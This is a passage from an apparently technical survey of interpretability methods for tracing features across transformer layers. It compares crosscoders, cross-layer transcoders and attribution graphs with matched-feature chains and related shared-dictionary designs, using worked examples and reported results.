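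A crosscoder can represent the feature as a single entry. Let the feature's direction at layer $\ell$ be $d^\ell$, with length 1, and its activation be $a$. If the encoder row for each of the four layers is $d^\ell/4$, every layer contributes $a/4$ and the sum is $a$. The four decoder vectors are the four directions, so the cosines between them show how the feature turns. The crosscoder can still link the feature across layers because it only requires the activation pattern to stay the same.

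A crosscoder can also merge features that a reader would want to keep separate. Suppose a feature at layer 2 responds to the word "Paris", and an MLP at layer 10 reads it and writes a perpendicular feature meaning "capital of France" on the same tokens. A crosscoder can save a dictionary entry by storing both as one feature whose direction changes suddenly at layer 10. A flow graph would show no close predecessor for the second feature in the previous residual stream, but it might show one in the MLP output, which would correctly suggest that the model computed the feature there. The crosscoder's only sign of this computation is the sudden change of direction.

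### A feature that becomes more specific

Crosscoders have more trouble with features that fire on somewhat different tokens at each layer, like the "evidence" and "special" features in GPT-2. Suppose a feature at layer 2 is active at strength 1 on 100 tokens containing "evidence". At layer 4, a court feature is active on 36 of these tokens and a science feature on the other 64, both at strength 1. The court and science directions, $c$ and $s$, are perpendicular unit vectors.

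If the crosscoder uses one feature for all 100 tokens, it can write only one direction at layer 4. The vector with the smallest squared error is the average,

$$0.36\,c+0.64\,s,$$

which has a length of 0.73 and leaves 46% of the squared activation at layer 4 unexplained. The profile would show a feature that persists, becomes a little weaker and changes direction. Some of the drift in the 18-layer model could come from this kind of smoothing, though nobody has measured how much.

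A crosscoder with a larger dictionary can use two features, one for the court tokens and one for the science tokens. Both would have the same decoder vector at layer 2 and different ones at layer 4, and the reconstruction would be perfect. But the dictionary would then contain two features that persist across the layers and no general "evidence" feature, although the model had only one "evidence" direction at layer 2. A researcher could look for such cases by searching for crosscoder features whose decoder vectors are nearly parallel at early layers and separate later.

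A description closer to that of separate autoencoders would use one general feature only at layer 2 and two specific features only at layer 4. This description has the same sum penalty as the two long features, but it uses three dictionary entries instead of two and has two features active on every token instead of one. A TopK rule or a joint-length penalty would therefore favour the two long features. Nearest-direction matching between separate dictionaries would record a split if the later directions still resembled the earlier one.

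### How many layers a feature really uses

A long decoder vector at a layer means that the crosscoder writes the feature there, but not that the feature's activation depends on what is present there. In *fmxcoders*, Demou, Koromilas and colleagues (2026) trained crosscoders with 16,384 features on eight middle layers of GPT-2 small, Pythia-410M, Pythia-1.4B and Gemma 2 2B. They measured both for each feature and found a large gap between the two.

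Norm coherence is the sum of the decoder lengths divided by the largest of them. It ranges from 1, for a feature that writes to a single layer, to 8, for one that writes equally to all eight. Functional coherence replaces the lengths with the relative change in the feature's activation when the input from one layer is set to zero:

$$c^{\mathrm f}=\frac{\sum_\ell S^\ell}{\max_\ell S^\ell},\qquad S^\ell=\mathbb{E}\left|\frac{z-z_{\text{without }\ell}}{z}\right| .$$

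If removing one layer lowers the activation by 80% and removing any one of the other seven lowers it by 10%, the functional coherence is $1.5/0.8\approx1.9$. For the standard crosscoder on Pythia-410M, the average norm coherence was above 7 and the average functional coherence was about 2.

Demou and colleagues regard this as a failure to learn cross-layer features and identify two causes. Each layer has its own independent encoder and decoder weights, so nothing ties a feature's vectors at different layers together. And the loss doesn't penalise a feature for relying on a single layer. Their design, the fmxcoder, changes both:

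- It replaces the independent weights with a product of three smaller arrays, so that every weight depends on one matrix for the stream coordinate, one for the feature and one for the layer. For Gemma 2 2B, each layer's matrix has only 384 entries, and all features share it. The ranks are chosen so that the total number of weights stays about the same as in a standard crosscoder.
- During training, it sets each layer's input to zero with a probability of 5%, while still requiring the crosscoder to reconstruct all eight layers. About a third of the tokens therefore have at least one layer missing, and a feature that reads only one layer has no input on 5% of them.

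The researchers tested the features on six tasks by classifying texts with the single best feature for each class. The table shows the average F1 score, which combines precision and recall, as a percentage.

| Model | Separate autoencoders | Standard crosscoder | fmxcoder without masking | fmxcoder with masking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 65.7 | 67.6 | 78.3 | 73.5 |
| Pythia-410M | 65.0 | 47.4 | 74.3 | 68.1 |
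| Pythia-1.4B | 64.6 | 47.0 | 78.4 | 71.2 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 64.8 | 51.2 | 81.9 | 73.0 |

On three of the four models, the standard crosscoder did much worse than separate autoencoders, and both kinds of fmxcoder did better than either. The fmxcoders also had 25–50% lower reconstruction error than the standard crosscoder, although on Gemma the error was still higher than that of separate autoencoders (2.03 against 1.58).

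The paper's main results come from different versions of the design. The version without masking gained 10 to 30 points in F1, but its functional coherence was no higher than the standard crosscoder's. Masking roughly doubled the coherence but reduced the F1 gain to between 6 and 24 points. On Pythia-410M, raising the masking probability to 10% brought the coherence to about 4 and lowered F1 by up to 14 points. Factorisation alone improved F1 without raising coherence, so low coherence can't be what made the standard crosscoders poor at classification.

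Features with high coherence seemed more meaningful. In the masked fmxcoder for Gemma, a feature for US states and cities had a functional coherence of 6.9, while one for digits had 1.0. Their norm coherences were similar, at 6.7 and 5.8. GPT-4o mini classified 3,319 of the Gemma fmxcoder's features as representing a concept, compared with 405 in the standard crosscoder. Across the four models, the fmxcoders had 3 to 13 times as many such features as the standard crosscoders. The researchers warn that GPT-4o mini does not always reliably distinguish concepts from surface patterns. They also trained each version only once per model and tested only eight middle layers.

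Functional coherence is also a limited test of spans. If a feature is present in the residual stream at all eight layers, the encoder can read it from any one of them and lose little. A weakly causal crosscoder reads each feature from one layer by design, so its functional coherence would be about 1 even for features that persist to the end of the model. A long span can therefore be real despite a low score, but the evidence for it then comes mostly from the decoder, which reflects whatever the other layers tend to contain when the feature is active.

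### What each approach records

| Event | Chain of matched features | Crosscoder |
|---|---|---|
| Persists | An accepted link at every step | One feature with long decoder vectors at all the layers |
| Appears | A feature without a match at the earlier layer | Decoder vectors close to zero before some layer |
| Vanishes | A feature without a match at the later layer | Decoder vectors close to zero after some layer |
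| Splits | Two later features with the same predecessor | Two features with parallel decoder vectors early on, or one feature with an averaged direction after the split |

A chain breaks if a dictionary along the way lacks the feature, or if the feature's direction or activations change too much from one dictionary to the next. A crosscoder avoids these breaks, but it depends on the feature firing on the same tokens, in the same proportions, at every layer the feature spans. When the feature doesn't, the crosscoder averages over the differences or splits the feature into several.

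Neither approach gives a reliable count of new features. In Delisle and Tan's crosscoders, the sparsity penalty changed both the number of layer-specific features and how they were divided between the two layers. Features specific to layer 16 outnumbered those specific to layer 12 by about 3 to 1 with the weakest penalty and by more than 100 to 1 with a stronger one. The same training produced no layer-specific features when both inputs came from the same layer, so these features do reflect some difference between the layers.

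Such features may still not represent clear concepts. *Insights on Crosscoder Model Diffing* (Mishra-Sharma, Bricken and colleagues) found that when a crosscoder covers two models instead of two layers, the features that belong to only one model tend to fire often and respond to several unrelated things. If this also happens across layers, the features that appear to be new would be the hardest to interpret.

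The two approaches also give very different estimates of how long features last. More than half of the features in GPT-2 small had no match at the next layer by Balcells and colleagues' standard. If half disappeared at random at every layer, only about 3% would last five layers, whereas many of the crosscoder features lasted for most of an 18-layer model. The models and criteria differ, and requiring a correlation of 0.95 between features in separate dictionaries is much stricter than requiring a decoder vector of substantial length. These results don't show which estimate is closer to the truth.

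### Comparing joint training with matching directly

One could compare a crosscoder feature with a chain by taking the feature's decoder vector at each layer, finding the nearest feature in that layer's separately trained dictionary, and testing whether the chain goes through the same features. No published study seems to have done this across layers. Lindsey and colleagues report only an informal impression that crosscoder features peaking at a layer resemble those of an autoencoder trained on that layer.

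The closest comparison is across four language models of about a billion parameters each, rather than across layers. In *SharedSAE*, Ognev, Vasson and colleagues (2026) trained one dictionary with a separate encoder and decoder for each model. They compared it with separate autoencoders, pairing each feature with the one in another model whose activations correlated most strongly with it. This pairing gives an upper limit on the correlations any one-to-one matching could achieve. The shared features' activations were still 1.8 times as correlated between models as those of the paired features, and the shared dictionary explained 96.6% as much variance as the separate autoencoders.

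Joint training can create some of this agreement. SPARC, an older shared dictionary, had higher correlations than SharedSAE when the active features were selected jointly across all four models, because this forced the features to fire on the same tokens. SharedSAE did better when the features were selected separately for each model. Ognev and colleagues had trained it for this case by using one randomly chosen model to select the features in half of the training steps, which resembles the layer masking in fmxcoders.

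An ordinary crosscoder gives each feature a single activation for all its layers, so one can't measure whether the layers agree. A comparable test would compute each feature's activation from one layer at a time and correlate the results. High correlations would mean that the feature is recognisable at each layer separately, which is necessary for a chain of matches to follow it. Researchers could run this test on the crosscoders in Gemma Scope 2.

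## Cross-layer transcoders compared with flow graphs

Crosscoders and chains of matched features follow features through the residual stream, but neither identifies which earlier features make a later one activate. Attribution graphs address that question for one prompt at a time. Researchers usually build them from transcoders, which predict an MLP block's output from its input. Transcoder features therefore describe what the MLP blocks compute, rather than the contents of the residual stream, as a residual stream autoencoder's features do.

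A link in a flow graph means that two features' decoder vectors point in similar directions, regardless of the text, whereas an edge in an attribution graph is the linear contribution of one active feature to another's input on a particular prompt. This contribution can be large even if the two features have unrelated directions, and it is negative if the first feature suppresses the second.

### The edge between two transcoder features

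Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda (2024), in *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits*, gave the formula for such an edge. It starts from the residual stream written as a sum. With $h_0$ as the token embedding, the stream entering the MLP block at layer $m$ is

$$h'_m=h_0+\sum_{\ell\le m}\mathrm{Attn}_\ell+\sum_{\ell<m}\mathrm{MLP}_\ell .$$

Now replace each MLP output by its transcoder's prediction, a constant plus $\sum_i z_i d_i$, where $z_i$ is the activation of feature $i$ and $d_i$ its decoder vector. A feature $t$ at layer $m$ has an encoder row $e_t$, and its input is $e_t\cdot h'_m$ plus a bias. Multiplying out the sum gives a separate term for every earlier feature $s$:

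$$z_s\,(d_s\cdot e_t).$$

This is the edge from $s$ to $t$. If the source has an activation of 4 and the product of the two vectors is 0.5, the source adds 2 to the target's input. The activation depends on the text, but the product is fixed once the transcoders are trained. The formula leaves out the normalisation before each MLP block, which rescales the stream by a different amount on each token. An exact version has to fix that scale at its value on the prompt.

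Sparse autoencoders do not give such a product for features on either side of an MLP block, because the block's neurons lie in between and their response to one feature depends on everything else in the input. Dunefsky and colleagues give the example of a feature for Polish surnames. Removing it on one text might show that it drives a later feature, but not whether English surnames would drive that later feature on another text. Transcoder weights can help with such questions without any text. For one feature in the first MLP of GPT-2 small, the researchers multiplied the encoder row by every token embedding. The highest-scoring tokens were "oglu", "owsky", "zyk", "chenko" and "kowski", which suggests that the feature responds to mostly Polish surnames.

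A flow graph uses the cosine similarity between two features' decoder vectors to measure whether they write the same direction. This formula instead takes the dot product of the source's decoder vector and the target's encoder row, which measures whether the target reads what the source writes. In an autoencoder, the two measures often agree because a feature's encoder row and decoder vector tend to point in similar directions. Laptev and colleagues accordingly describe the decoder–encoder matrix as similar in some sense to the permutations of SAE Match. In a transcoder, a feature can read one direction and write another, so the two measures disagree where the MLP computes something new.

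Attention adds edges between tokens. A head moves information from an earlier token to a later one by multiplying the earlier token's stream vector by a fixed matrix and by an attention score. If we take the scores as given, this step is also linear, so the same expansion assigns each feature on the earlier token a share of the target's input.

### Edges in a cross-layer transcoder

Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, extended the method to cross-layer transcoders at Anthropic in March 2025. Each feature of a CLT has a separate decoder vector for every MLP output it can write to, from its own layer onwards. The prediction for layer $\ell$ adds up the contributions of all features from layers up to $\ell$:

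$$\hat y_\ell=\sum_{k\le \ell}W_{\mathrm{dec}}^{k\to\ell}\,a^{k},$$

where $a^k$ contains the activations of the features that read at layer $k$. Suppose that a source $s$ reads at layer $\ell_s$ and a target $t$ at a later layer $\ell_t$. Everything that the source writes before layer $\ell_t$ can reach the target, so the edge sums over those layers:

$$A_{s\to t}=a_s\sum_{\ell_s\le\ell<\ell_t}\left(d_s^{\ell}\right)^{\top}J_\ell\,e_t .$$

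The matrix $J_\ell$ adds up all the routes from the source's token at layer $\ell$ to the target's token at layer $\ell_t$, through residual connections and attention heads. If source and target are on the same token and no attention head is involved, $J_\ell$ is the identity and the edge weight is the source's activation times a sum of decoder–encoder products.

The edges are linear only because Ameisen and colleagues hold the attention patterns and normalisation factors at their values from the original run. They also add the CLT's reconstruction error back at every layer and token. Each error becomes a node with outgoing edges but no incoming ones, since no feature accounts for it. With these changes, every target's input is exactly the sum of its incoming edges, and the model's output on the prompt exactly matches the original.

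That agreement follows from the construction, so it is not evidence that the CLT uses the same mechanism as the model. Without the corrections, the largest CLT for an 18-layer model predicted the same next token as the model on about half the test prompts. The test included only tokens that the model predicted correctly with less than 80% confidence, which leaves out the easy cases.

Full graphs can have millions of edges even for short prompts. Ameisen and colleagues therefore remove the nodes that influence the output least, which typically leaves a tenth of the nodes and reduces the explained behaviour by about 20%.

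### A feature that persists through ten layers

Suppose a feature for Copenhagen appears at layer 1 and stays in the residual stream, in the same direction, through layer 10. A separate autoencoder at each layer has to reconstruct the whole stream, so each of the ten dictionaries needs a feature for Copenhagen. The flow graph joins these features into a chain of ten nodes and nine links.

In a transcoder graph, the length of the chain depends on whether the MLP blocks change the feature. If layers 2 to 10 do not change it, even per-layer transcoders need only one node, because the residual connection carries the direction forward and no later MLP output contains it. But models seem to amplify many features across layers. Ameisen and colleagues point out that the residual stream grows with depth, so a feature that stays the same size becomes a smaller part of the input to later blocks.

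Suppose the first MLP writes the Copenhagen direction with length 1, and each of the next nine adds another 0.3. Per-layer transcoders represent this with ten nodes. If each node reads the direction that the earlier ones wrote, there are 45 edges among them and 512 paths from the first node to a target at layer 11. A CLT can use one feature with ten decoder vectors, so one edge to the target replaces all 512 paths. If the target's encoder row is a unit vector in the same direction, the sum in the formula for that edge is $1+9\times0.3=3.7$.

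*How Do Linear Probes Emerge?* (2026) describes per-layer transcoders as tending to rediscover the same feature at each layer, and credits cross-layer transcoders (CLTs) with separating new features from those carried forward. A CLT also avoids broken chains because it does not need a separate copy of the feature at each layer.

### From Texas to Austin

Suppose a model completes "The capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". It first activates a feature for Texas on the token "Dallas". An attention head copies half of that activation to the last token, where a later MLP combines Texas with the request for a capital to produce Austin. Let the directions for Texas, the request and Austin be perpendicular unit vectors $t$, $c$ and $u$. The transcoder feature for the MLP step has the encoder row $0.6\,t+0.6\,c$, the decoder vector $u$ and a threshold of 4.

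| Source | Activation | Share reaching the last token | Product with encoder row | Edge | Cosine with target's decoder vector |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Texas | 10 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 3.0 | 0 |
| Request for a capital | 4 | 1 | 0.6 | 2.4 | 0 |

The two edges add up to 5.4, which is above the threshold of 4, so the Austin feature is active. Both sources are needed, since neither reaches the threshold alone. Without Texas, the input falls to 2.4 and the feature switches off, although the Texas edge was only 3.0. The edges add linearly to the target's input, but because of the threshold, removing a source can change the target's activation by more than the value of that source's edge.

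A flow graph does not link the Texas feature to the Austin feature, because the cosine between their directions is 0. As in the earlier Paris example, the graph may trace the Austin feature to the right MLP block, but it would not show what the block used to compute that feature. If the two directions overlapped enough to pass a lenient cutoff, the graph would link them, but only because they share a subject, and it could just as easily link Texas to Houston.

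### How much shorter the paths become

Ameisen and colleagues measure path length by following influence from the input tokens to the output. They take the absolute value of every edge and scale each node's incoming edges to add to 1. A path's strength is the product of its scaled edges, so a path with edges of 0.5 and 0.4 has a strength of 0.2. The table shows their values for two example prompts, with ten million features in each kind of transcoder.

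| Prompt and measure | CLT | Per-layer transcoders |
|---|---|---|
| Capital-city analogy, average path length | 2.3 | 3.7 |
| "Examiner interviews are available via", replacement score | 0.61 | 0.37 |
| "Examiner interviews are available via", completeness score | 0.80 | 0.78 |

The replacement score is the share of influence on the output that traces back to the input tokens rather than to an error node. Completeness also counts partly explained paths, by measuring how much of the input to the important nodes comes from features. The similar completeness scores suggest that single steps were about equally well explained, and that the CLT's main advantage on this prompt was unbroken paths.

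The figures 2.3 and 3.7 come from single prompts, so they are not general averages. On a larger set of pretraining texts, the researchers also found shorter paths with CLTs, and switching from per-layer to cross-layer transcoders improved the two scores more than any other change of method.

The CLT shortens paths partly by removing repeated copies of features. When the model completed the analogy "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", the per-layer graph contained a path of length 7 made entirely of Copenhagen features, which the CLT reduced to features at layer 1. But the per-layer graph also showed Copenhagen features activating a Denmark feature, after which the Copenhagen and Denmark features reinforced each other over several layers. The CLT graph did not show this exchange. Ameisen and colleagues acknowledge that if the exchange also happens in the model itself, the CLT misrepresents the mechanism.

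### When one node hides several steps

Lange and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits*, tested this concern on a small network whose mechanism they had set by hand. The network has two MLP layers and computes (a XOR b) AND (c XOR d) from four inputs, each 1 or −1. XOR is true when its two inputs differ. Four neurons in the first layer compute the parts:

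$$\mathrm{ReLU}(a-b-1),\quad \mathrm{ReLU}(b-a-1),\quad \mathrm{ReLU}(c-d-1),\quad \mathrm{ReLU}(d-c-1).$$

One neuron in the second layer adds them up and subtracts 1, so it is positive only if both XORs are true.

The CLT reproduced both layers perfectly on all 16 possible inputs, yet none of its second-layer features activated. Eight first-layer features worked as a lookup table. Four of them each activated on one of the input combinations for which the answer is true, and added the final result directly to the second layer's output. The resulting graph goes from input to answer in one step, although the real network can't compute the answer without its second-layer neuron. Per-layer transcoders also reproduced both layers perfectly, but kept both steps.

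Replacement and completeness scores could not reveal this mistake. The CLT makes no reconstruction error here, so error nodes have no influence in its graph, which would score perfectly on both.

Lange and colleagues trace the shortcut to the training objective. Ameisen and colleagues penalise each feature by

$$\lambda\tanh\!\left(c\,\|d_s\|\,a_s\right),$$

where $\|d_s\|$ is the joint length of the feature's decoder vectors and $c$ is a constant. As in a crosscoder, the joint length favours shared features. If $c\,a_s=1$, a feature that writes with length 1 to ten layers has a penalty of about $1.0\,\lambda$, compared with $7.6\,\lambda$ for ten features that each write to one layer. This bias is useful when a feature really persists, but it also rewards an early feature that bypasses the steps in between. Under a TopK rule, extra decoder vectors cost nothing at all.

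Trained models show the predicted shift towards early layers. In GPT-2 small, Lange and colleagues found that layer 0 of a CLT often had more than three times as many active features as later layers. Per-layer transcoders trained together on the same data had roughly equal numbers at every layer. The researchers also built attribution graphs for Gemma 2 2B on several dozen prompts. In the CLT graphs, nearly all the contribution to the output came from features at layers 0 and 1, while with per-layer transcoders it accumulated steadily with depth. The Gemma comparison is weaker because the two sets of transcoders came from different teams and may differ in more than their architecture.

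A larger CLT has a similar profile. In *Cross-Layer TopK*, Zhuo, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained CLTs on Qwen3-8B-Base, a 36-layer model, keeping only the 360 highest-scoring features on each token across all layers. On average, 13.8 of them were at layer 3 and 14.4 at layer 16, but only 0.9 at the last layer. The researchers conclude that features from earlier layers partly reconstruct the last layers' outputs. Their scoring rule probably contributes to the low count at the last layer, since it multiplies a feature's activation by the joint length of its decoder vectors and so favours features that write to many layers. We can't tell from these counts whether the earlier features are shortcuts or features that the last layers merely amplify.

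The clearest disagreement on a real prompt concerns the MIT software licence, which Gemma 2 2B has memorised. After "publish, distribute, sublicense, and/or", the model predicts "sell". Per-layer transcoders showed that two groups of features together produced this answer, one for words about selling and one for lists of present-tense verbs. The verb features activated on 11 of 20 new prompts containing such lists and on none of 20 control prompts. Suppressing them made the model predict "selling" instead of "sell", with a similar effect on an invented licence.

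The CLT had no counterpart to the verb features. Its graph connected the output mostly to features at layers 0 and 1, as if the model had looked up the memorised text. A researcher with only the CLT graph would conclude that grammar plays no part in the prediction. The steering results are evidence against that conclusion, but they don't establish that the rest of the per-layer graph is right. Lange and colleagues concede that nobody knows the true mechanism, that the model may use a shallow lookup, and that shortcuts possible with 16 inputs may be impractical for most of what a language model does.

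Readers of the online write-up by Lange and colleagues raised other doubts. One described the licence case as a single feature that one CLT had missed. Another had trained CLTs for Qwen 3 with a penalty that adds up the decoder lengths layer by layer. Lange and colleagues consider this the most promising remedy, but the reader saw little change in how active features spread over the layers. If that result holds up, the joint length can't be the whole explanation.

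Lange and colleagues also propose a test for individual nodes, which is to prevent later layers from reading what earlier ones wrote. The behaviour should remain intact if the layers merely reinforce one feature, but break if the later layers transform an intermediate result. Letting each feature write only to the next few layers, for example five, would limit the longest shortcuts and reduce the computation needed for training, but would again divide a feature that persists across many layers into several nodes.

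Matching features across layers does not create this particular incentive, because each dictionary has to describe its own layer. The chain of matched features will include an intermediate feature if the stream contains it and the dictionary recovers it. But the chain will not show how that feature was used, so in the toy network it would list the right features without the connections between them.

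### Checking edges by intervention

An experimenter can test an attribution graph's predictions on the same prompt. In the Texas example, suppressing the Texas feature should switch off the Austin feature and lower the probability of "Austin". Ameisen and colleagues removed every feature in the graphs for 20 prompts, one at a time, and compared the change in later features with the influence predicted by the graph. The rank correlation was 0.72, so stronger predicted influence usually went with a larger effect.

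Some of this agreement is almost automatic. With attention held fixed, a direct edge is the target's response to the source's decoder vectors, so removing the source removes exactly that contribution. The same arithmetic affects the removal tests of flow-graph links. Ameisen and colleagues therefore regard effects further along a path, which are harder to predict, as the real test. One layer after a change, the activation shifts in the replacement and original models had a cosine similarity of about 0.8, but the differences grew considerably over later layers. Per-layer transcoders had broadly similar cosines, so such errors are not specific to CLTs.

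Researchers' choices in these experiments can also make the graph look more accurate than it is. A CLT feature writes to many layers, so they have to choose a range of layers in which to change its output. In the case studies, they typically reported the range with the largest effect, and they often had to set features to negative multiples of their original values to change the model's output noticeably.

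Attribution graphs also don't explain why attention goes to a particular token, because they treat attention patterns as fixed. For example, when a text mentions "Aunt Sally" and later ends in "Aunt", a model predicts "Sally". The attribution graph shows that information came from the earlier "Sally", but not that attention went there because "Aunt" came before it. A flow graph would not show this either.

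### Training cost and coverage

Matching needs only dictionaries that already exist, while a CLT requires a joint training run. Barez and colleagues count the parameters of a CLT for a model with $L$ layers, a stream of $d$ entries and $ed$ features per layer as

$$\frac{e d^2}{2}\left(L^2+3L\right).$$

Separate autoencoders for the same layers have $2Led^2$ parameters, so the cross-layer transcoder (CLT) has $(L+3)/4$ times as many. For Gemma 2 2B with $e=32$, this is about 64 billion parameters, compared with about 9 billion. Ameisen and colleagues estimate that training a CLT with two million features for that model would take roughly 210 hours on one H100 GPU, and training one with five million features for Gemma 2 9B would take about 3,844 hours. They also found that CLTs did at least as well as per-layer transcoders for the same training compute, because they needed fewer features in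 total.

Others can reuse a trained CLT. Lin (2025), in Neuronpedia's newsletter *Interpretability Orgs, Assemble!*, pointed to open-source CLTs, and Zhuo and colleagues have published theirs. But a published CLT may be inaccurate in the layers a researcher needs. The best version for Qwen3-8B left 27% of the variance in MLP outputs unexplained on average, and when every layer had the same number of features, the unexplained share exceeded 40% in layers 15–19. Barez and colleagues state that middle layers often show higher fidelity, so accuracy probably has to be checked layer by layer for each model. They also report few applications of CLTs so far, which they attribute to the difficulty of training and using them.

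Flow graphs cover more features than attribution graphs. With 16,384 features at each of Gemma 2 2B's 26 layers, matching assigns candidate predecessors to more than 400,000 features without running the model on any text. An attribution graph covers only the features active on one prompt, so by default it omits features whose absence matters. Even several hundred attribution graphs might miss a rare feature.

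Transcoder weights can also link features across a whole dictionary without using any activations. Each link is a sum of decoder–encoder products, which Ameisen and colleagues call a virtual weight. The main problem is interference. Because millions of features share one residual stream, many pairs have large virtual weights although they are never active together. Even among the largest positive weights in a sample of 1,000 features, a significant share belonged to pairs that never fired together in about 150 million tokens. *Sparse-to-Sparse Feature Learning for Cross-Layer Analysis and Steering* likewise treats such products as potential coupling rather than exact causal contributions.

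Adding activation data removes many of these false links. For a source $i$ and a target $j$ with virtual weight $V_{ij}$, Ameisen and colleagues compute

$$\frac{\mathbb{E}[a_j a_i]}{\mathbb{E}[a_j]}\,V_{ij},$$

which multiplies the weight by the source's average activation, giving more importance to tokens where the target is strongly active. A pair that never fires together gets 0. For a feature that promotes names of games, this ranking removed many unrelated partners and kept the sensible ones, such as a feature for the sport ultimate frisbee. It also raised some links with tiny weights simply because their features often fire together, and it hides inhibition, since a feature that reliably switches another off is rarely active at the same time.

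## Dictionaries trained to correspond across layers

Some designs lie between separate dictionaries and full joint models such as crosscoders and CLTs. Some researchers train one ordinary autoencoder on several layers, so that a feature keeps the same index at all of them. Others train a dictionary for each layer with an objective that rewards links to the next layer's dictionary.

### One autoencoder for all layers

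Lawson, Farnik and colleagues (2024), in *Residual Stream Analysis with Multi-Layer SAEs*, trained a single autoencoder on the residual stream at every layer, treating each layer's vector as a separate training example. Each feature has one decoder vector for all layers and a separate activation at each layer, whereas a crosscoder feature has one activation and a separate decoder vector for each layer. Because blocks only add to the stream, the researchers expected a feature that became active on a token at one layer to stay active on that token at later layers.

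Instead, most features were active at several layers over 10 million tokens, but at only one layer on a single prompt. To measure this, the researchers turned the activations of feature $j$ on token $t$ into a distribution over layers:

$$P(L=\ell\mid t,j)=\frac{f_j(h_{t,\ell})}{\sum_{\ell'}f_j(h_{t,\ell'})}.$$

The distribution of a feature's activation over layers has a variance of 0 if the feature is active at only one layer. A feature that is equally active at layer 4 on one token and at layer 8 on another has a variance of 0 on each token, but 4 when the tokens are pooled. On average, a feature's pooled variance was 54–88% of the variance over all features. The variance on a single token was about 1–10% of the feature's pooled variance.

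These percentages still allow a typical feature to last up to about three layers on one token, which is much shorter than the spans of many crosscoder features. If activation is spread evenly over a 12-layer model, the total variance is about 11.9. A feature with 70% of that has a pooled variance of 8.3, and 1–10% of 8.3 is between 0.08 and 0.8. Equal activity at two neighbouring layers gives a variance of 0.25, and at three layers 0.67, both within that range.

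One possible reason is that a feature's direction changes with depth until the fixed encoder row no longer detects it. Lawson and colleagues tried to correct for this with a tuned lens, a set of linear maps that convert each layer's residual stream into the last layer's form. Features were then active at somewhat more layers on single tokens, but the overall pattern stayed similar. However, tuned-lens maps are trained to predict the model's final output, so they may not align individual features.

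The dictionary might also contain several copies of one feature, each for a different layer. The researchers looked for pairs of features with similar decoder vectors and found few compared with a control set of noisy copies. This test would miss copies whose decoder vectors point in very different directions.

Sharing a dictionary also works better for some models than others. Replacing a layer's activations with their reconstruction raised the loss by 0.40–0.57 on the Pythia models but by 1.48 on Gemma 2 2B, even after longer training.

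### Groups of layers and a router

Ghilardi, Belotti and colleagues (2024), in *Group-SAE*, shared a dictionary only among neighbouring layers with similar activations. They measured the average angle between the streams at two layers, scaled so that 0 means the same direction and 1 the opposite one. They chose the smallest number of groups that kept the largest distance within a group, averaged over groups, below 0.2, or 36 degrees. This gave six groups for Pythia-160M, nine for Pythia-410M and six for Pythia-1B, with at most four layers in each. The last layer kept its own dictionary. Grouping cut the computation by 43–54% and left about 1.5 percentage points more of the variance unexplained.

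Across 1 million tokens, a feature's activity usually peaked at one layer of its group and spread to neighbouring layers, with more spread in larger models. These counts combine all tokens, so they would look the same whether a feature stayed active through several layers on one token or fired at different layers on different tokens. Lawson and colleagues' results suggest that firing at different layers on different tokens is more common.

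Shi, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Route Sparse Autoencoder to Interpret Large Language Models*, used a router, a small linear map that scores each layer based on the sum of all the layers' streams. For each token, only the stream from the highest-scoring layer goes to the shared autoencoder. They applied this method to the middle half of Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct's 16 layers. The routing weights were highest for the shallowest and deepest layers in this range and lower in between. Shallow layers gave features for words, such as "Olympics", and deeper ones gave features for sentence patterns, such as "more X than Y".

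The autoencoder takes input from only one layer per token, so it can't show whether a feature is present at two layers of the same token. The routing weights may not show where features are strongest either, because training rewards only low reconstruction error, and the router may give higher weights to layers that are easy to reconstruct. Shi and colleagues say their method is not yet optimised for finding cross-layer features.

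### Training on the change between layers

Other designs keep a dictionary for each layer but change what it has to learn. *ReSAE* (2026) fits a linear map from one selected layer to the next and trains the later autoencoder only on what the map fails to predict:

$$r_{m+1}=h_{m+1}-(A_m h_m+c_m).$$

The later dictionary should then contain only what is new at its layer, so nobody has to match the features carried over. But "new" means anything a linear map cannot predict from the same token, so the method has the same limitation as the maps Szablewski and Masiak fitted.

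*Jacobian Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) instead trains two TopK autoencoders together, one on an MLP block's input and one on its output. The objective encourages each input feature to affect only a few output features, as measured by the Jacobian, the matrix of derivatives of the output feature activations with respect to the input feature activations. With 32 active features on each side, at most 1,024 entries can be nonzero on one token, and training pushes many of those towards zero. The links can change from token to token and cover a single MLP block, whereas the next method trains links between all neighbouring layers.

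### Predicting the next layer's code

Kaneko, Niwa and Baldwin, in *Sparse-to-Sparse Feature Learning for Cross-Layer Analysis and Steering*, train each layer's features to predict which features are active at the next layer, and how strongly. Let $x_t$ be the residual stream entering layer $t$. A TopK encoder turns it into a code $z_t$, the list of feature activations, and a decoder predicts the stream one layer later:

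$$z_t=\mathrm{TopK}(W^{t}_{\mathrm{enc}}x_t+b^{t}_{\mathrm{enc}}),\qquad \hat x_{t+1}=W^{t}_{\mathrm{dec}}z_t+b^{t}_{\mathrm{dec}}.$$

Training has two phases:

- **Pretraining.** Each layer keeps 64 active features and minimises $\|\hat x_{t+1}-x_{t+1}\|^2$. The last layer learns to reproduce the model's output probabilities instead.
- **Fine-tuning.** The number of active features falls to 32, and training moves from the last layer back to the first. The encoder of layer $t+1$, already trained and now frozen, encodes both the real stream $x_{t+1}$ and the prediction $\hat x_{t+1}$. Layer $t$ learns to minimise the difference between the two codes, $\|\hat z_{t+1}-z_{t+1}\|^2$.

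The researchers reduce the number of active features between the two phases because a layer could otherwise repeat its pretrained prediction. They also tried training from the first layer to the last, which gave weaker steering results on every model.

The backward order probably affects which features the dictionaries contain. A feature at layer 14 helps in fine-tuning only if it helps predict the code at layer 15, so fine-tuning does little to preserve a feature that the model uses at layer 14 and then drops. Kaneko and colleagues acknowledge that their schedule may suppress features that contribute less to the prediction. Counting vanishing features in these dictionaries would therefore probably underestimate how many the model has. Newly appearing features are less likely to be lost, because layer 15's dictionary is already fixed when training reaches layer 14.

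### The coupling matrix and its two summaries

To compare methods, Kaneko and colleagues multiply the next layer's encoder by this layer's decoder:

$$M^{t}=W^{t+1}_{\mathrm{enc}}W^{t}_{\mathrm{dec}}.$$

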